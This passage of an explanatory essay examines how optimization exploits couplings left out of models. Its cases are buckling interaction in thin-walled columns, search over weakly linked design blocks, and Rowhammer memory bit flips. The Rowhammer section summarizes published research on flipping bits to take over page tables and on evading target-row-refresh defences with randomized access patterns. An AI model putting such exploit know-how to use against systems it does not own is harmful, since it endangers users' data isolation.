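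These components should also be easier to copy than Thompson's circuit. The solver calculates from the shape of the metal and the properties of the materials, which a factory can reproduce within known tolerances. It does not model the accidental variations of an individual chip, so the search cannot exploit them.

A learned model makes couplings faster to compute only if its training data contain them. Someone first has to discover that an effect exists, as the Sussex researchers did with the oscilloscope, and then add it to the simulation. A network trained on a solver that covers only the chip would not lead a search to Layzell's radio, because the solver leaves out the computers across the room.

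## Columns optimized to buckle in two ways at once

The Sussex searches exploited couplings that raised a circuit's score, but in thin-walled columns a neglected coupling can make the optimized design weaker than predicted. Engineers may calculate strength from a model that treats two kinds of failure as independent, when in reality each makes the other worse. The design that looks best in this model is the one that the neglected effect weakens most.

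### Bending and rippling

If you press the ends of a plastic ruler together, it stays straight until the force reaches a certain value, and then it bows out sideways. This is buckling. The plastic has not broken, but the straight shape has stopped being stable. For a column whose ends are free to turn, Euler's formula puts the critical load at

N = π²EI / L²,

where L is the length, E is the stiffness of the material, and I measures how far the material lies from the middle of the cross-section. Doubling the length cuts this *bending load* to a quarter. Spreading the same metal out into a wide tube raises it.

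A thin-walled tube can also buckle locally, meaning its flat sides ripple while the column as a whole stays straight. The stress at which this happens is proportional to the square of the ratio of the wall's thickness to its width, so thin, wide walls ripple at lower stress. The total force on the column when rippling starts is its *rippling load*.

Neither kind of buckling is especially dangerous by itself, as long as the material stays elastic. The corners of the tube hold the edges of each wall straight, so a wall can carry more load after it ripples. A column that has begun to bow keeps carrying roughly the load at which it bowed. But Shen and Wadee (2017) explain in *Imperfection sensitivity of thin-walled rectangular hollow section struts susceptible to interactive buckling* that triggering both kinds of buckling at once can lead to violent collapse.

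### Why equal loads look best

A designer making a square tube of fixed length from a fixed amount of metal can choose only its width, and a wider tube has thinner walls. The bending load grows with the square of the width, while the rippling load falls with its fourth power. Making the tube 10% wider raises the bending load by 21% and lowers the rippling load by 32%.

A designer who treats the two failures as independent takes the smaller load as the strength of the tube. That strength is greatest when the two loads are equal, because otherwise the designer could raise the smaller load by moving metal from one part of the tube to another.

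The same reasoning gives the lightest tube for a required strength. Suppose a tube would buckle by bending at 100 kilonewtons (about the weight of ten tonnes) and by rippling at 200. If the designer makes the tube 7% wider and its walls 19% thinner, both loads become 100 kilonewtons and the tube contains 13% less metal. That is a large saving in an aircraft, which has many such thin-walled members.

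Engineers call this approach simultaneous mode design. Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, also uses the name "naive design". He reserves the term "mode interaction" for cases in which the design process has brought the two buckling loads together.

### Van der Neut's column

The standard analysis of what happens at this point is van der Neut's *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members* (1969). His model column has two flat plates, called flanges, that carry the whole load, and side walls that only hold the flanges in place. Dubina and Ungureanu go through the calculation in *Erosion of Interactive Buckling Load of Thin-Walled Steel Bar Members* (2014). For a column with no flaws, it runs as follows.

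1. A flange shortens in proportion to its load until it ripples. From then on its stiffness is only 0.4083 of the original, so each additional newton shortens it about two and a half times as much as before.
2. Suppose the column has just reached the rippling load and bends very slightly. The flange on the inside of the bend takes on more load, with its reduced stiffness. The flange on the outside sheds load, so its ripples flatten and it regains its full stiffness.
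3. Together, the two flanges give the column 2 × 0.4083 / (1 + 0.4083), or 0.58, of its original resistance to bending.
4. The column is therefore stable at the rippling load only if 0.58 times its original bending load exceeds the rippling load.

The result depends on the column's length. In the table below, the rippling load is 100 kilonewtons, and L₁ is the length at which the bending load is also 100 kilonewtons.

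| Length | Bending load by Euler's formula (kN) | What a flawless column does |
|---|---|---|
| More than L₁ | Below 100 | Bends at its bending load |
| 0.76 to 1 times L₁ | 100 to 172 | Collapses suddenly on reaching 100 |
| 0.64 to 0.76 times L₁ | 172 to 245 | Begins to bend at 100, but does not collapse suddenly |
| Less than 0.64 times L₁ | Above 245 | Ripples at 100, then carries up to 0.41 times its bending load |

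A column collapses abruptly at 100 kilonewtons, well below the 170 at which Euler's formula predicts it will buckle by bending. Someone who calculated the load for each kind of buckling separately would correctly predict buckling at 100, but would expect harmless ripples instead of collapse.

Real flanges are never perfectly flat, so van der Neut then gave his flanges a slight waviness in the same pattern as the ripples. A wavy plate loses stiffness as soon as it carries any load, so the column bends before it reaches either of the calculated loads. Waves with an amplitude of 0.2 times the flange thickness reduced the strength by 30%. The reduction was greatest where the bending and rippling loads coincided. A slight bow in the whole column had a similar effect.

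Waves of this size also nearly eliminated the sudden collapse. A more accurately made column is therefore stronger but gives less warning before it fails.

### What the lighter tube really carries

A simplified version of this calculation, which describes the ripples in each flange with a single wave pattern, also gives a loss of 30% when the rippling and bending loads are equal, but only 11.5% when the rippling load is twice the bending load. These figures show how the 13% saving in metal affects the tube's real strength, if its walls behave like van der Neut's flanges and the dents are 0.2 thicknesses deep both before and after the saving.

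| | Original tube | Lighter tube |
|---|---|---|
| Metal used | 100% | 87% |
| Bending load (kN) | 100 | 100 |
| Rippling load (kN) | 200 | 100 |
| Real strength with dents (kN) | 88.5 | 70 |

If the owner applies a safety factor of 1.25 and allows 80 kilonewtons on either tube, the original holds but the lighter one fails. Both tubes have the coupling, but the original's surplus resistance to rippling kept the effect small, and the optimization removed that surplus. Scaling up the lighter tube until it actually carries 88.5 kilonewtons takes about 15% more metal, which makes it as heavy as the original, so the whole saving came from the model's error.

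The column's two buckling loads would rarely be so close by chance, just as two pendulums rarely have nearly the same frequency unless someone has matched them. But the designer brings the loads together without knowing that it matters, because the weight calculation favours equal loads.

### Thompson's thesis

Michael Thompson, a British engineer (not the Thompson who evolved circuits), saw this as a general danger of optimization. *Michael Thompson*, a survey of his work, lists two relevant papers from 1972. One, written with G. M. Lewis, is about the optimum design of thin-walled compression members. The other, which is three pages long, is called "Optimization as a generator of structural instability".

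In papers from 1972 to 1974, Thompson argued that as designers optimize a structure further, it tends towards a compound failure, in which several kinds of buckling act together. Such a failure is apt to be unstable and may involve a coupling the designer did not suspect. Thompson and Giles Hunt later treated these instabilities with the mathematics of branching solutions in *A bifurcation theory for the instabilities of optimization and design* (1977), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

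The same reasoning applies to structures that can fail in more than two ways. A designer can save metal wherever a failure load is higher than required, so continued optimization brings more and more of these loads down to the required value. A designer who checks each load separately then sees a structure that is exactly strong enough in every respect. Byskov describes an analysis of cylindrical shells with stiffening ribs in which two overall buckling modes interact with one local mode. This analysis can predict greater sensitivity to flaws than one with only two modes.

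This is only a tendency, because buckling modes with similar loads do not always weaken each other. According to Byskov, van der Neut's column may be sensitive, neutral or insensitive to flaws, depending on the ratio of its two buckling loads.

Omissions can also make a structure look weaker than it is, as they did in some early calculations. Byskov gives the example of a truss column, a long lattice whose individual bars can buckle between joints while the whole lattice bends. The first analyses treated each stretch of bar as separate from the next, and so overestimated how much the two kinds of buckling together weaken the column. The engineer Srinivasan Sridharan found a similar overestimate in an early study of stiffened panels, which had left out a stabilizing term.

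### The gain shrinks but the design may still be good

Byskov concedes that flaws reduce the strength of the naive design, but adds that it "may still be the best". Dubina and Ungureanu agree, writing that the loss of strength is greatest where the two buckling loads are close together, but that the remaining strength is still highest there. A design that loses much of its strength can still be stronger than alternatives that started out much weaker.

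The next table gives the loads, in kilonewtons, from the simplified calculation for square tubes of the same length and weight, all with dents 0.2 wall thicknesses deep.

| Width compared with the equal-loads tube | Bending load | Rippling load | Strength if the failures were independent | Strength with coupling and dents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% narrower | 64 | 244 | 64 | 60 |
| 10% narrower | 81 | 152 | 81 | 71 |
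| 5% narrower | 90 | 123 | 90 | 72 |
| Equal loads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| 10% wider | 121 | 68 | 68 | 64 |

The first step, from 20% to 10% narrower, adds 17 kilonewtons according to the model and 11 in reality. The remaining steps to the equal-loads tube add another 19 according to the model but hardly change the real strength. The best tube is about 5% narrower than the equal-loads tube and only 2 kilonewtons stronger. A designer who ignores the coupling therefore chooses nearly the right shape but overestimates its strength by about 42%.

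These exact figures hold only for van der Neut's idealized column, which assumes that the metal never yields. Byskov warns that the model's numbers have no importance for practice. *Local-overall interaction buckling of inelastic columns* (Becque, 2014) later added inelastic behaviour to the model. More realistic calculations still give the same flat curve. Shen and Wadee describe 1976 work by René Maquoi and Charles Massonnet on square box columns of constant weight with realistic flaws. The strength curves were very flat around the point where the two loads are equal, and no column came close to its calculated buckling load.

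The predicted strength therefore needs correcting, but the shape needs little change. The tube with equal buckling loads is dangerous only if someone relies on the uncorrected prediction.

### Design rules and the size of the loss

Engineers measure the loss as the fraction by which the real strength falls short of the calculated buckling load. Dubina and Ungureanu use four classes proposed by the Romanian engineer Victor Gioncu:

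- weak interaction, with a loss of up to 10%
- moderate interaction, from 10% to 30%
- strong interaction, from 30% to 50%
- very strong interaction, above 50%.

They say ordinary design codes and their safety factors can handle the first two classes. Strong and very strong interactions require detailed computer simulations that include realistic structural flaws. Thin-walled beams are usually in the moderate class, but thin-walled columns that ripple and bend at the same time are in the strong or very strong class.

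The loss can be hard to predict because it depends on the shape of the flaws as well as their size. Dubina and Ungureanu report simulations of a steel channel 96 millimetres deep whose flanges end in small lips. Their measure of the loss ranged from 0.28 to 0.49 depending on the shape of the initial flaw, a range that would place the same channel on three different European design curves.

Physical tests support the view that engineers can optimize such members safely. Ye, Hajirasouliha and Becque (2018), in *Experimental investigation of local-flexural interactive buckling of cold-formed steel channel columns*, crushed 36 steel channels, three of each combination of four cross-sections and three lengths. They folded all of them from strip of the same width and thickness, so channels of equal length contained the same amount of steel. A search program had chosen the dimensions of one cross-section,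 and another was a standard commercial product. The optimized channels carried up to 26% more load than the standard ones.

This search scored each candidate with formulas from Eurocode 3, the European standard for steel structures. The formulas account for the load that rippled walls can still carry and for the extra bending that rippling causes in a channel, so the optimizer's model already included an estimate of the coupling. The search also did not make the two loads equal. In all four cross-sections, the walls rippled at a load well below the column's bending load. Eurocode 3's predictions were safe throughout, and often quite conservative for columns that failed by both modes together.

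Another design rule, the Direct Strength Method, did much worse in calculations by Shen and Wadee. The method is a set of formulas in the North American specification for cold-formed steel. According to *General formulation for the strength of thin-walled cold-formed steel columns* (Batista and Matsubara, 2020), engineers mostly use this method to allow for interacting modes. Shen and Wadee studied a rectangular steel tube of 60 by 120 millimetres with walls one millimetre thick. The tube ripples under a load of about 24.6 kilonewtons. They gave it the largest flaws Eurocode 3 tolerates, a bow of one thousandth of its length and waves of 0.6 millimetres in the walls.

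When the bending load is also 24.6 kilonewtons, the Direct Strength Method deducts 22.2%, which leaves about 19 kilonewtons. Shen and Wadee's models predict a loss of about 40%, which leaves only about 15. General safety factors might cover the difference, but engineers also need those factors for uncertain loads and poor workmanship. The rule also limits the interaction to columns whose bending load is between about 0.7 and 1.5 times the rippling load, but the models show it over a much wider range. A formula that Shen and Wadee fitted to their results still gives a loss of about 30% when the bending load is half the rippling load. Making the two loads unequal therefore recovers less of the lost strength in this tube than in van der Neut's model.

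More accurate manufacturing reduces the loss only slowly. Shen and Wadee found that when the two buckling loads are nearly equal, the loss grows roughly with the cube root of the size of the flaws, so halving it means making the flaws about eight times smaller. By their formula for the 4.8-metre tube, flaws at one sixtieth of the permitted size would still reduce its strength by about 9%. Flaws that small would be a bow of 0.08 millimetres over the whole length and waves of 0.01 millimetres in the walls.

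Correcting the design formula is much easier. After Shen and Wadee replaced two constants in the rule, it matched their simulations to within a few per cent. They stress that the new constants apply only to the shapes they studied, so other cross-sections need further simulations. Their evidence also comes from calculations for one cross-section in perfectly elastic steel, while Ye and colleagues tested real channels against a different code. The two results are compatible, and together they show that a rule that is safe for one family of columns may not be safe for another. A student project at Imperial College London, Alushi's *Design of Thin-Walled Steel Structures Susceptible to Interactive Buckling* (2025), again examined rectangular steel columns that are light and efficient but can be highly sensitive to flaws when the two kinds of buckling interact.

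## Searching part by part: when ignoring couplings pays

The designer who ignored the coupling between bending and rippling overestimated the column's strength by 42% but still chose nearly the best shape. This happens in many other systems, and it supports the main reply to the argument, that an optimizer usually does better by ignoring weak couplings. Searching all the parts of a system together takes far more trials than searching them one at a time. Also, near a smooth peak, the score lost by ignoring a weak coupling is much smaller than the coupling's own effect.

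### The cost of searching everything at once

Suppose a design consists of twelve yes-or-no choices. Testing every possible design takes 2¹² = 4,096 trials. But if the choices fall into three blocks of four, and the blocks do not affect one another, a searcher can try all 16 settings of one block with the others fixed, keep the best, and move to the next. This takes 48 trials and finds the same best design.

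| Choices per block | Number of blocks | Trials needed if the blocks are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 48 |
| 6 | 2 | 128 |
| 12 | 1 | 4,096 |

The gap grows quickly with the size of the problem. Thirty yes-or-no choices in five independent blocks of six take 320 trials to search block by block and more than a billion to search all together.

A searcher with few trials can therefore do better by ignoring even a fairly large coupling. Suppose a design has three blocks with 16 settings each, every setting has a random score between 0 and 1, and the design's score is the average over its blocks. Searching block by block reaches 0.94 on average after 48 trials, while the best of 48 designs picked at random from the 4,096 possible ones averages about 0.84. Now add a coupling that raises or lowers the score of any design by at most c. A searcher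 who chooses each block by its own score still gets at least 0.94 − c on average, and the best of the 48 random designs averages at most 0.84 + c. The divided search therefore stays ahead if c is below 0.05. With 4,096 trials, the undivided search can test every design and find the best one whatever the coupling is, so the divided search can at most equal it.

All this assumes that the searcher has grouped the right choices together. Marengo and Dosi (2003), in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, give a small example of what happens when the grouping is wrong. They rank the eight settings of three switches. The best is 100 (only the first switch on), and the second best is 010. A searcher who changes one switch at a time and accepts only improvements cannot leave 010, because the three neighbouring settings, 110, 011 and 000,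 rank third, fourth and sixth. The search can end there from seven of the eight starting points. If the searcher may change the first two switches together, it can reach the best setting from every starting point.

Marengo and Dosi add that finding the ideal way to divide a problem is harder than solving the problem itself, so in practice a searcher has to guess which choices belong together or learn it from experience with similar problems.

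### Simulated searches on problems with weak links

Frenken, Marengo and Valente (1999) tested how such guesses perform in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation* by simulating searchers who divide the same problem in different ways. In their model, which comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, each of twelve yes-or-no choices contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how that choice and the choices linked to it are set. The computer draws these numbers at random, and a design's score is their average.

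There were 180 searchers, 30 for each of the block sizes 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. At each step, a searcher picked one of its blocks, changed some or all of the choices in it at random, and kept the change if the whole design's score went up.

In one problem, the twelve choices fell into three independent blocks of four. The researchers moved each searcher to a new random design every 1,000 steps, so that a lucky start would not decide the result. Searchers who split the choices into blocks of one, two or three soon got stuck. Those who used blocks of four all reached the best design quickly. Blocks of six, which cut one of the true blocks in half, worked more slowly and left some searchers stuck. Searchers who treated all twelve choices as one block improved steadily but very slowly.

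Frenken and colleagues then linked one choice in each block of four to a choice in the next block. Strictly speaking, the problem no longer splits into separate parts, and only the undivided search is sure to find the best design from any start. This time they also made the searchers compete. Every ten steps, the computer replaced the 30 lowest-scoring searchers with copies of 30 survivors. Each copy kept its parent's block size but started from a random design.

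Searchers with blocks of four, which ignored the links between blocks, came to dominate the population. Even searchers with blocks of three, which don't match the true structure, did better than the undivided searchers. This is partly because removing the worst performers every ten steps rewards speed. The undivided searchers also lost on a problem with no parts, although only they could reliably solve it.

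Marengo and Dosi followed two searches for longer on a problem that cannot be divided without loss. One search changed a single choice at a time, and the other could change all twelve at once. The single-choice search led for the first 180 steps but then got stuck. The other kept improving slowly and found the best design after more than 3,000 steps.

The early lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curves show typical single runs. If the designs were ranked at random, as in other tests in the same paper, a design one choice away from a good one is no more likely to be good than any other, so changing one choice at a time should bring no advantage per trial, on average. Dividing a search saves trials only if similar designs tend to have similar scores, as they do in a problem made of weakly linked parts.

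Exact division is rarely possible. Marengo and Dosi found that even a few links spread across the twelve choices usually rule out any division that guarantees the best design. Smaller blocks are enough if the searcher accepts any of the best few per cent of designs, and each choice removed from the largest block halves the expected search time. In the example of the three blocks of four, ignoring the weak links shrinks the largest block from twelve choices to four but gives up the guarantee of finding the best design.

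Smaller blocks are not always the quickest way to improve, however. In another experiment, Marengo and Dosi changed the ranking of the designs at intervals. The more often they changed it, the more the population shifted towards large blocks, and in the extreme case only searchers that did not divide the problem were left. This happened even when every choice was independent of all the others.

A test problem from the same paper helps explain this. Each string of twelve binary digits is scored by the number it represents, from 0 to 4,095. Starting from 0, flipping one random digit gains 341 on average, while setting all twelve at random gains about 2,048. At 4,094, one short of the maximum, flipping a random digit reaches the maximum one time in twelve, but setting all twelve at random reaches it only once in 4,096 tries. Large random changes are thus useful for improving a poor design, and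 small ones for finishing a good one.

The best division therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the number of trials. For twelve choices in weakly linked blocks of four, a searcher with one or two trials and a bad design should change all twelve. With a few dozen trials, searching the blocks separately is best. Undivided search is worth the effort only when there are thousands of trials and the last small gain matters.

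Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, uses this difference in speed to explain why multicelled organisms are nearly decomposable at every level. He argues that under ordinary mutation, crossover and natural selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness, and so reproduce, much faster than others. Selection acts on the whole organism, so it favors an improvement in one organ only if the change does not upset the others. Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, likewise say that modularity lets evolution adapt one module without harmful side effects elsewhere.

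Speed can favor organisms made of parts, but other work suggests that selection does not always leave the links between those parts unused. A speaker at a 2001 meeting of historians and philosophers of biology warned that Simon's argument may mislead, according to a summary in the meeting's programme (ISHPSSB, 2001). In the speaker's simulations, selection on many genes at once tied together even elements that seemed unrelated, through interactions that spanned the whole organism. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* reports that the mathematical conditions for separating fast changes within parts from slow changes between them hold over a fairly wide range of parameters, but only for some ways of dividing the problem.

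### Parts that judge only their own results

The searchers in these simulations changed one block at a time but judged each change by its effect on the whole design. In an organization, each team often judges changes by their effect on its own component, so it can make a change that improves that component but harms the others.

*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) begins with an example from Intel. Up to 500 people worked on the Itanium chip, in groups that each designed one module. When engineers sped up slow signals in one module, they disrupted timing in other modules, and a single change could affect the work of several hundred people.

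Their simulation had 30 yes-or-no choices in five true modules of six each, with strong links inside each module and a few links between modules. Scores again came from Kauffman's model. The simulated designers did not know the true modules and divided the choices into between one and 30 blocks of equal size. In each period, they tried flipping one choice in every block at the same time and kept each flip if it improved that block's own score. The results below are averages over 100 runs.

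| Number of blocks | Average score of the whole design |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 after 100 periods, 0.685 after 1,000 |
| 5 (the true modules) | 0.680 after 100 periods, with little further gain |
| 30 | Moves up and down between about 0.565 and 0.575 |

A random design scores 0.5 on average. The true modules did best over 100 periods, even though their designers ignored the links between them. The undivided design took far longer and ended less than 1% higher. But it made only one attempt per period while the true modules made five, so part of the early difference came from parallel work.

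Designers who used 30 blocks judged each choice by itself, ignoring the strong links as well as the weak ones. Each block kept changing in response to changes in the others, and the whole design stopped improving after about ten periods. In the simulation by Frenken and colleagues, searches with small blocks only got stuck, because a searcher who checks the whole score never accepts a change that lowers it. Ignoring couplings when scoring changes is therefore more harmful than ignoring them when choosing which changes to try.

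Small mistakes in the number of blocks hardly mattered. After 100 periods, designs with three or six blocks scored about as well as those with the true five, while designs with 10, 15 or 30 scored clearly worse. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that a designer who is unsure should choose too few blocks rather than too many.

When ten simulated firms could also copy one another's better blocks, the five-block firms reached 0.718. On average, each block too many reduced the score by 0.0075, and each block too few reduced it by 0.0059. When firms could only copy, having too many blocks was better than having too few, because copying a large block replaces many good choices along with the bad ones.

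The simulations support ignoring couplings that are small everywhere, but they provide little evidence about a coupling that is usually tiny and occasionally enormous. In Kauffman's model, a link between blocks affects the contribution of one choice, so with twelve choices and contributions between 0 and 1, it can change the score by at most a twelfth. Ethiraj and Levinthal got similar results when they drew the contributions from distributions with longer tails, but they used the same distribution for every choice and did not give the weak links rare large effects of their own.

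### Why ignoring a weak coupling costs so little

So far the choices have been yes or no. When designers can adjust variables continuously, there is a second reason to ignore weak couplings. The score is level at the top of a smooth peak, so a small error in position barely lowers it. Doubling the error makes the drop four times as large.

Consider a system with two parts, whose settings are x and y and whose score is

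x − x²/2 + y − y²/2 + e·x·y.

The last term is the coupling, and e measures its strength. A designer who ignores the coupling sets both x and y to 1. The model predicts a score of 1 for this design, but the real score is 1 + e.

A designer who includes the coupling looks for the point at which a small change in either variable no longer helps. This requires 1 − x + e·y = 0 and 1 − y + e·x = 0. For e between −1 and 1, both settings should be 1/(1 − e), which gives a score of 1/(1 − e). The loss from ignoring the coupling is the difference between the two scores,

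1/(1 − e) − (1 + e) = e²/(1 − e).

As a share of the best attainable score, that is exactly e².

| Coupling strength e | Score when ignoring the coupling | Best attainable score | Share lost | Share lost with a first correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 25% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 10.00 | 81% | 66% |

At e = 0.1, the model underestimates the score of its chosen design by 0.1, but that design scores only about 0.01 below the best one. A model can therefore be much worse at predicting scores than at choosing designs, as it was for the thin-walled columns.

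If the designer makes a rough allowance for the coupling and sets both variables to 1 + e, the share lost falls from e² to e⁴, as the last column of the table shows. When the coupling is weak, this correction recovers nearly all of the small loss, so a more accurate model would improve the result very little.

Control engineers have used this property since the 1960s. An automatic controller for a large system, such as several linked power stations, must keep many quantities near their targets without using too much effort. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, engineers can calculate the best controller exactly, but the equations for the whole system may be too large to solve conveniently. In 1969, Petar Kokotović and colleagues published the ε-coupling method, where ε is the strength of the links between subsystems.

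1. Set ε to zero and calculate the best controller for each subsystem separately.
2. Work out how the controller should change in proportion to ε, and then, if necessary, in proportion to ε², ε³ and so on. Each of these corrections requires only equations the size of a subsystem.
3. Stop after a few corrections and use the resulting controller on the real, coupled system.

A controller that includes corrections up to order εᵐ performs worse than the best one by order ε²ᵐ⁺². With no corrections the loss is of order ε², and with the first-order correction it is of order ε⁴, as in the two-part example. This holds only for sufficiently small ε. With stronger links, separately designed controllers may fail to keep the combined system stable, and the loss is then unbounded.

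The designer in the two-part example does not need a formula for the coupling if they can measure the real system's score. Starting from x = y = 1, the designer adjusts x until the score stops rising, then does the same with y, and repeats. Each adjustment multiplies the remaining distance from the best setting by e. When e is 0.1, one round leaves a loss of less than 0.01%. When e is 0.9, getting within 1% of the best score takes eleven rounds.

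### Where the small loss stops being small

The calculation assumes that the score has one clearly curved peak and that the search stays near it. Whether a coupling counts as weak depends on how sharply the score of each part falls away from its peak. Suppose the coupling stays at 0.1 but the scores of the separate parts shrink to a ninth of their former size, so the score becomes

(x − x²/2)/9 + (y − y²/2)/9 + 0.1·x·y.

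This is the earlier example with e = 0.9, apart from an overall factor of nine. The designer who ignores the coupling now loses 81% of the attainable score instead of 1%. The coupling is no stronger than before, but there is much less to gain from the ordinary part of the task.

In the extreme case, a setting z has no effect on the ordinary score. Suppose z ranges from 0 to 1,000 and the coupling adds 0.001 points for every unit of z. A designer who ignores the coupling has no reason to move z and may leave it at 0, losing the full point available at 1,000. The loss is now proportional to the coupling's strength instead of its square, and it grows with the range of z. The unconnected cells in Thompson's evolved chip had settings of this kind, so even a weak physical effect was enough to determine which settings survived selection.

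The rule of small losses also fails when there are several peaks. Suppose the ordinary score has peaks of 1.00 and 0.99, and the coupling lowers the first by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05. A designer who ignores the coupling picks the first and gets 0.95, although 1.04 was available. The loss of 0.09 is just under the limit of 0.10, which is twice the coupling's largest effect. Halving the coupling to 0.025 reduces the loss only to 0.04, whereas near a single smooth peak it would reduce the loss to a quarter of its original size.

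Retuning the parts does not help here if the designs between the two peaks are worse, as they were with the three switches. The searcher then has to change several settings at once, and the number of combinations to try grows with the number of settings that have to change together.

The limit of twice the largest effect gives little protection if the coupling grows large away from the usual states. If the coupling in the two-part example is instead 0.001·x³·y³, and x and y range from 0 to 6, it adds only 0.001 to a score of 1 at the usual design, x = y = 1. Someone who measured its effect there and applied the calculation for a smooth peak would estimate the loss from ignoring it at about 0.00001.

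At x = y = 6, the ordinary part of the score is −24, but the coupling adds 46.7, so the total is 22.7. This best design scores more than twenty times as high as the usual one, but measurements near the usual design don't reveal it. Moving both settings together from 1 to 6 first lowers the score, which is −3.9 when both are 4. Changing only x from 1 to 6 lowers it to about −11.3. A searcher who makes small improvements or tunes one part at a time will therefore stay near the usual design, however many trials are available.

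Yet this design is not hard to find by varying both parts together. If x and y are drawn at random from their full range, about one pair in twenty scores higher than the usual design. In this example, a few dozen such draws would probably achieve more than any amount of careful work on each part separately.

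## Bit flips between neighbouring rows of computer memory

A coupling that is negligible near the usual states can be large far from them, and computer memory provides a well-measured example. Programmers assume that reading one memory address leaves the data at every other address unchanged, and operating systems depend on this to keep users' data separate. But opening a row of memory cells slightly disturbs the rows beside it. A program that makes the chip open one row a few hundred thousand times in a fraction of a second can change bits it has no permission to access. Researchers call this effect *Rowhammer*.

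### How one row disturbs another

Nearly every computer uses dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor. The cells form rows, and a block of rows that share a buffer is called a bank. To read data, the chip must open a whole row, which copies its contents into the buffer. It must then write the data back and close the row before it can open another in the same bank. The charge also leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row at a fixed interval, typically 64 milliseconds.

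Each time a row opens and closes, cells in the adjacent rows lose a little extra charge, which the next refresh restores. A bit flips only if a neighbouring row opens often enough between two refreshes for these losses to add up. The smallest number of openings that flips a bit is the chip's *threshold*.

In *RowHammer*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016) summarize the experiments that brought the effect to public attention in 2014. They tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014, opening each row every 55 nanoseconds for 64 milliseconds, or about 1.2 million times. Bits flipped in 110 of the modules, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. It took at least 139,000 openings to flip a bit. No bits flipped if the openings were more than 500 nanoseconds apart, or if the memory refreshed at least every 8 milliseconds. These limits allow roughly 130,000 and 145,000 openings between refreshes,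 close to the measured minimum.

To reach 139,000 openings in 64 milliseconds, a program has to open the same row every 460 nanoseconds on average. Ordinary programs almost never do this, because the processor keeps recently used data in a cache and answers repeated reads from there. Kim and colleagues wrote a short program that forced every read to reach the memory chip and made two rows open and close in turn. It flipped thousands of bits on three Intel machines and a few dozen on an AMD machine. A second program read a single address over and over, so the row stayed open, and no bits flipped. The disturbance therefore came from opening and closing rows, not from reading them.

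Chip makers had been packing cells more tightly, which strengthened the disturbance and reduced the charge that protected each bit. Modules from all three major manufacturers began to fail at about the same time, in 2010 and 2011. This happened partly because the manufacturers were optimizing for density and their tests did not detect the disturbance. A complete test of one module could take days or weeks, and the cells that flipped were almost never the ones that leaked charge fastest on their own. People later began looking for ways to flip bits on purpose and exploited the disturbance to do so.

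The effect is much more dependable than the ones in Thompson's evolved circuit. Over ten repetitions, more than 70% of the failing cells failed every time, and the number of errors differed by less than 15% between 30°C and 70°C. As with the evolved circuits, people could use the coupling before they could fully explain it. Kim and colleagues listed three possible mechanisms, and *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) compared device models with measurements and still found gaps and inconsistencies.

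### What a flipped bit does to a security proof

Most random bit flips would corrupt some data or crash a program. But in 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien showed that an ordinary program could use bit flips to take over a computer, as the survey *Exploring the Horizon* (2023) describes. They flipped bits in the page tables, where the operating system records which parts of memory each program may use. A wrong bit there can give a program access to the page tables, and from there to all of memory. The disturbance moves a tiny amount of charge, but the computer's permission system amplifies its effect, much as Layzell's transistors amplified stray radio waves.

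Suppose engineers prove that an operating system never lets one program change another's data, using a model of the hardware in which a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. The proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, also assume that the hardware works as specified. Such proofs remain valid despite Rowhammer, but they don't apply to a computer whose memory breaks the assumption. Kim and colleagues concluded that software cannot isolate programs from one another unless every level of the system is secure.

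This complicates Garrabrant's argument that mathematical proof protects against strong optimization. A proof rules out every attack within its model, however hard anyone searches, but not attacks that use a coupling the model omits.

Engineers could repair the proof by adding the coupling to the model. The new assumption would be that no bit flips until a neighbouring row has opened T times since the last refresh, and the hardware would have to guarantee that the count never reaches T. Kim and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this. Each time a row closes, the hardware refreshes one of its two neighbours with a probability of 0.1%, so each neighbour has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being refreshed. The chance that a neighbour goes without a refresh for 139,000 consecutive closings is 0.9995¹³⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10³¹. This defence slowed programs by only 0.2% on average.

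The guarantee depends on an accurate value of T. If a newer chip had a threshold of 10,000, the same defence would fail in about 0.7% of attempts, and an attacker can make many attempts per second. Thresholds have been falling. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) tested 1,580 chips and found that newer ones were more vulnerable. It also simulated five leading defences and found that they either could not scale to expected future chips or would slow those chips down badly. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoRD*, are still working on how to measure a chip's threshold quickly and reliably.

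### Searching for patterns that defences miss

Manufacturers built a defence called target row refresh into DDR4, the fourth generation of this memory. The chip looks for rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and manufacturers do not publish how it selects them.

Researchers got around this by testing many access patterns on real modules. One tool, TRRespass, overloaded the tracker by mixing decoys with the rows that mattered, and flipped bits in 13 of 42 modules. It opened every row in a pattern equally often. A later tool, Blacksmith, randomly varied how often and when each row opened, and flipped bits in all 40 modules its developers tried. As with Thompson's chip, measurements were enough to guide the choice of pattern, because a pattern that evades the tracker flips more bits.

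The two teams tested different modules, so the 31% and 100% figures are only roughly comparable. But Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, ran both tools on other people's computers and also found a large gap. Blacksmith flipped bits in 40 of the 299 tests it completed, and TRRespass in 2 of 217. When Blacksmith succeeded, the first flip took about an hour on average.

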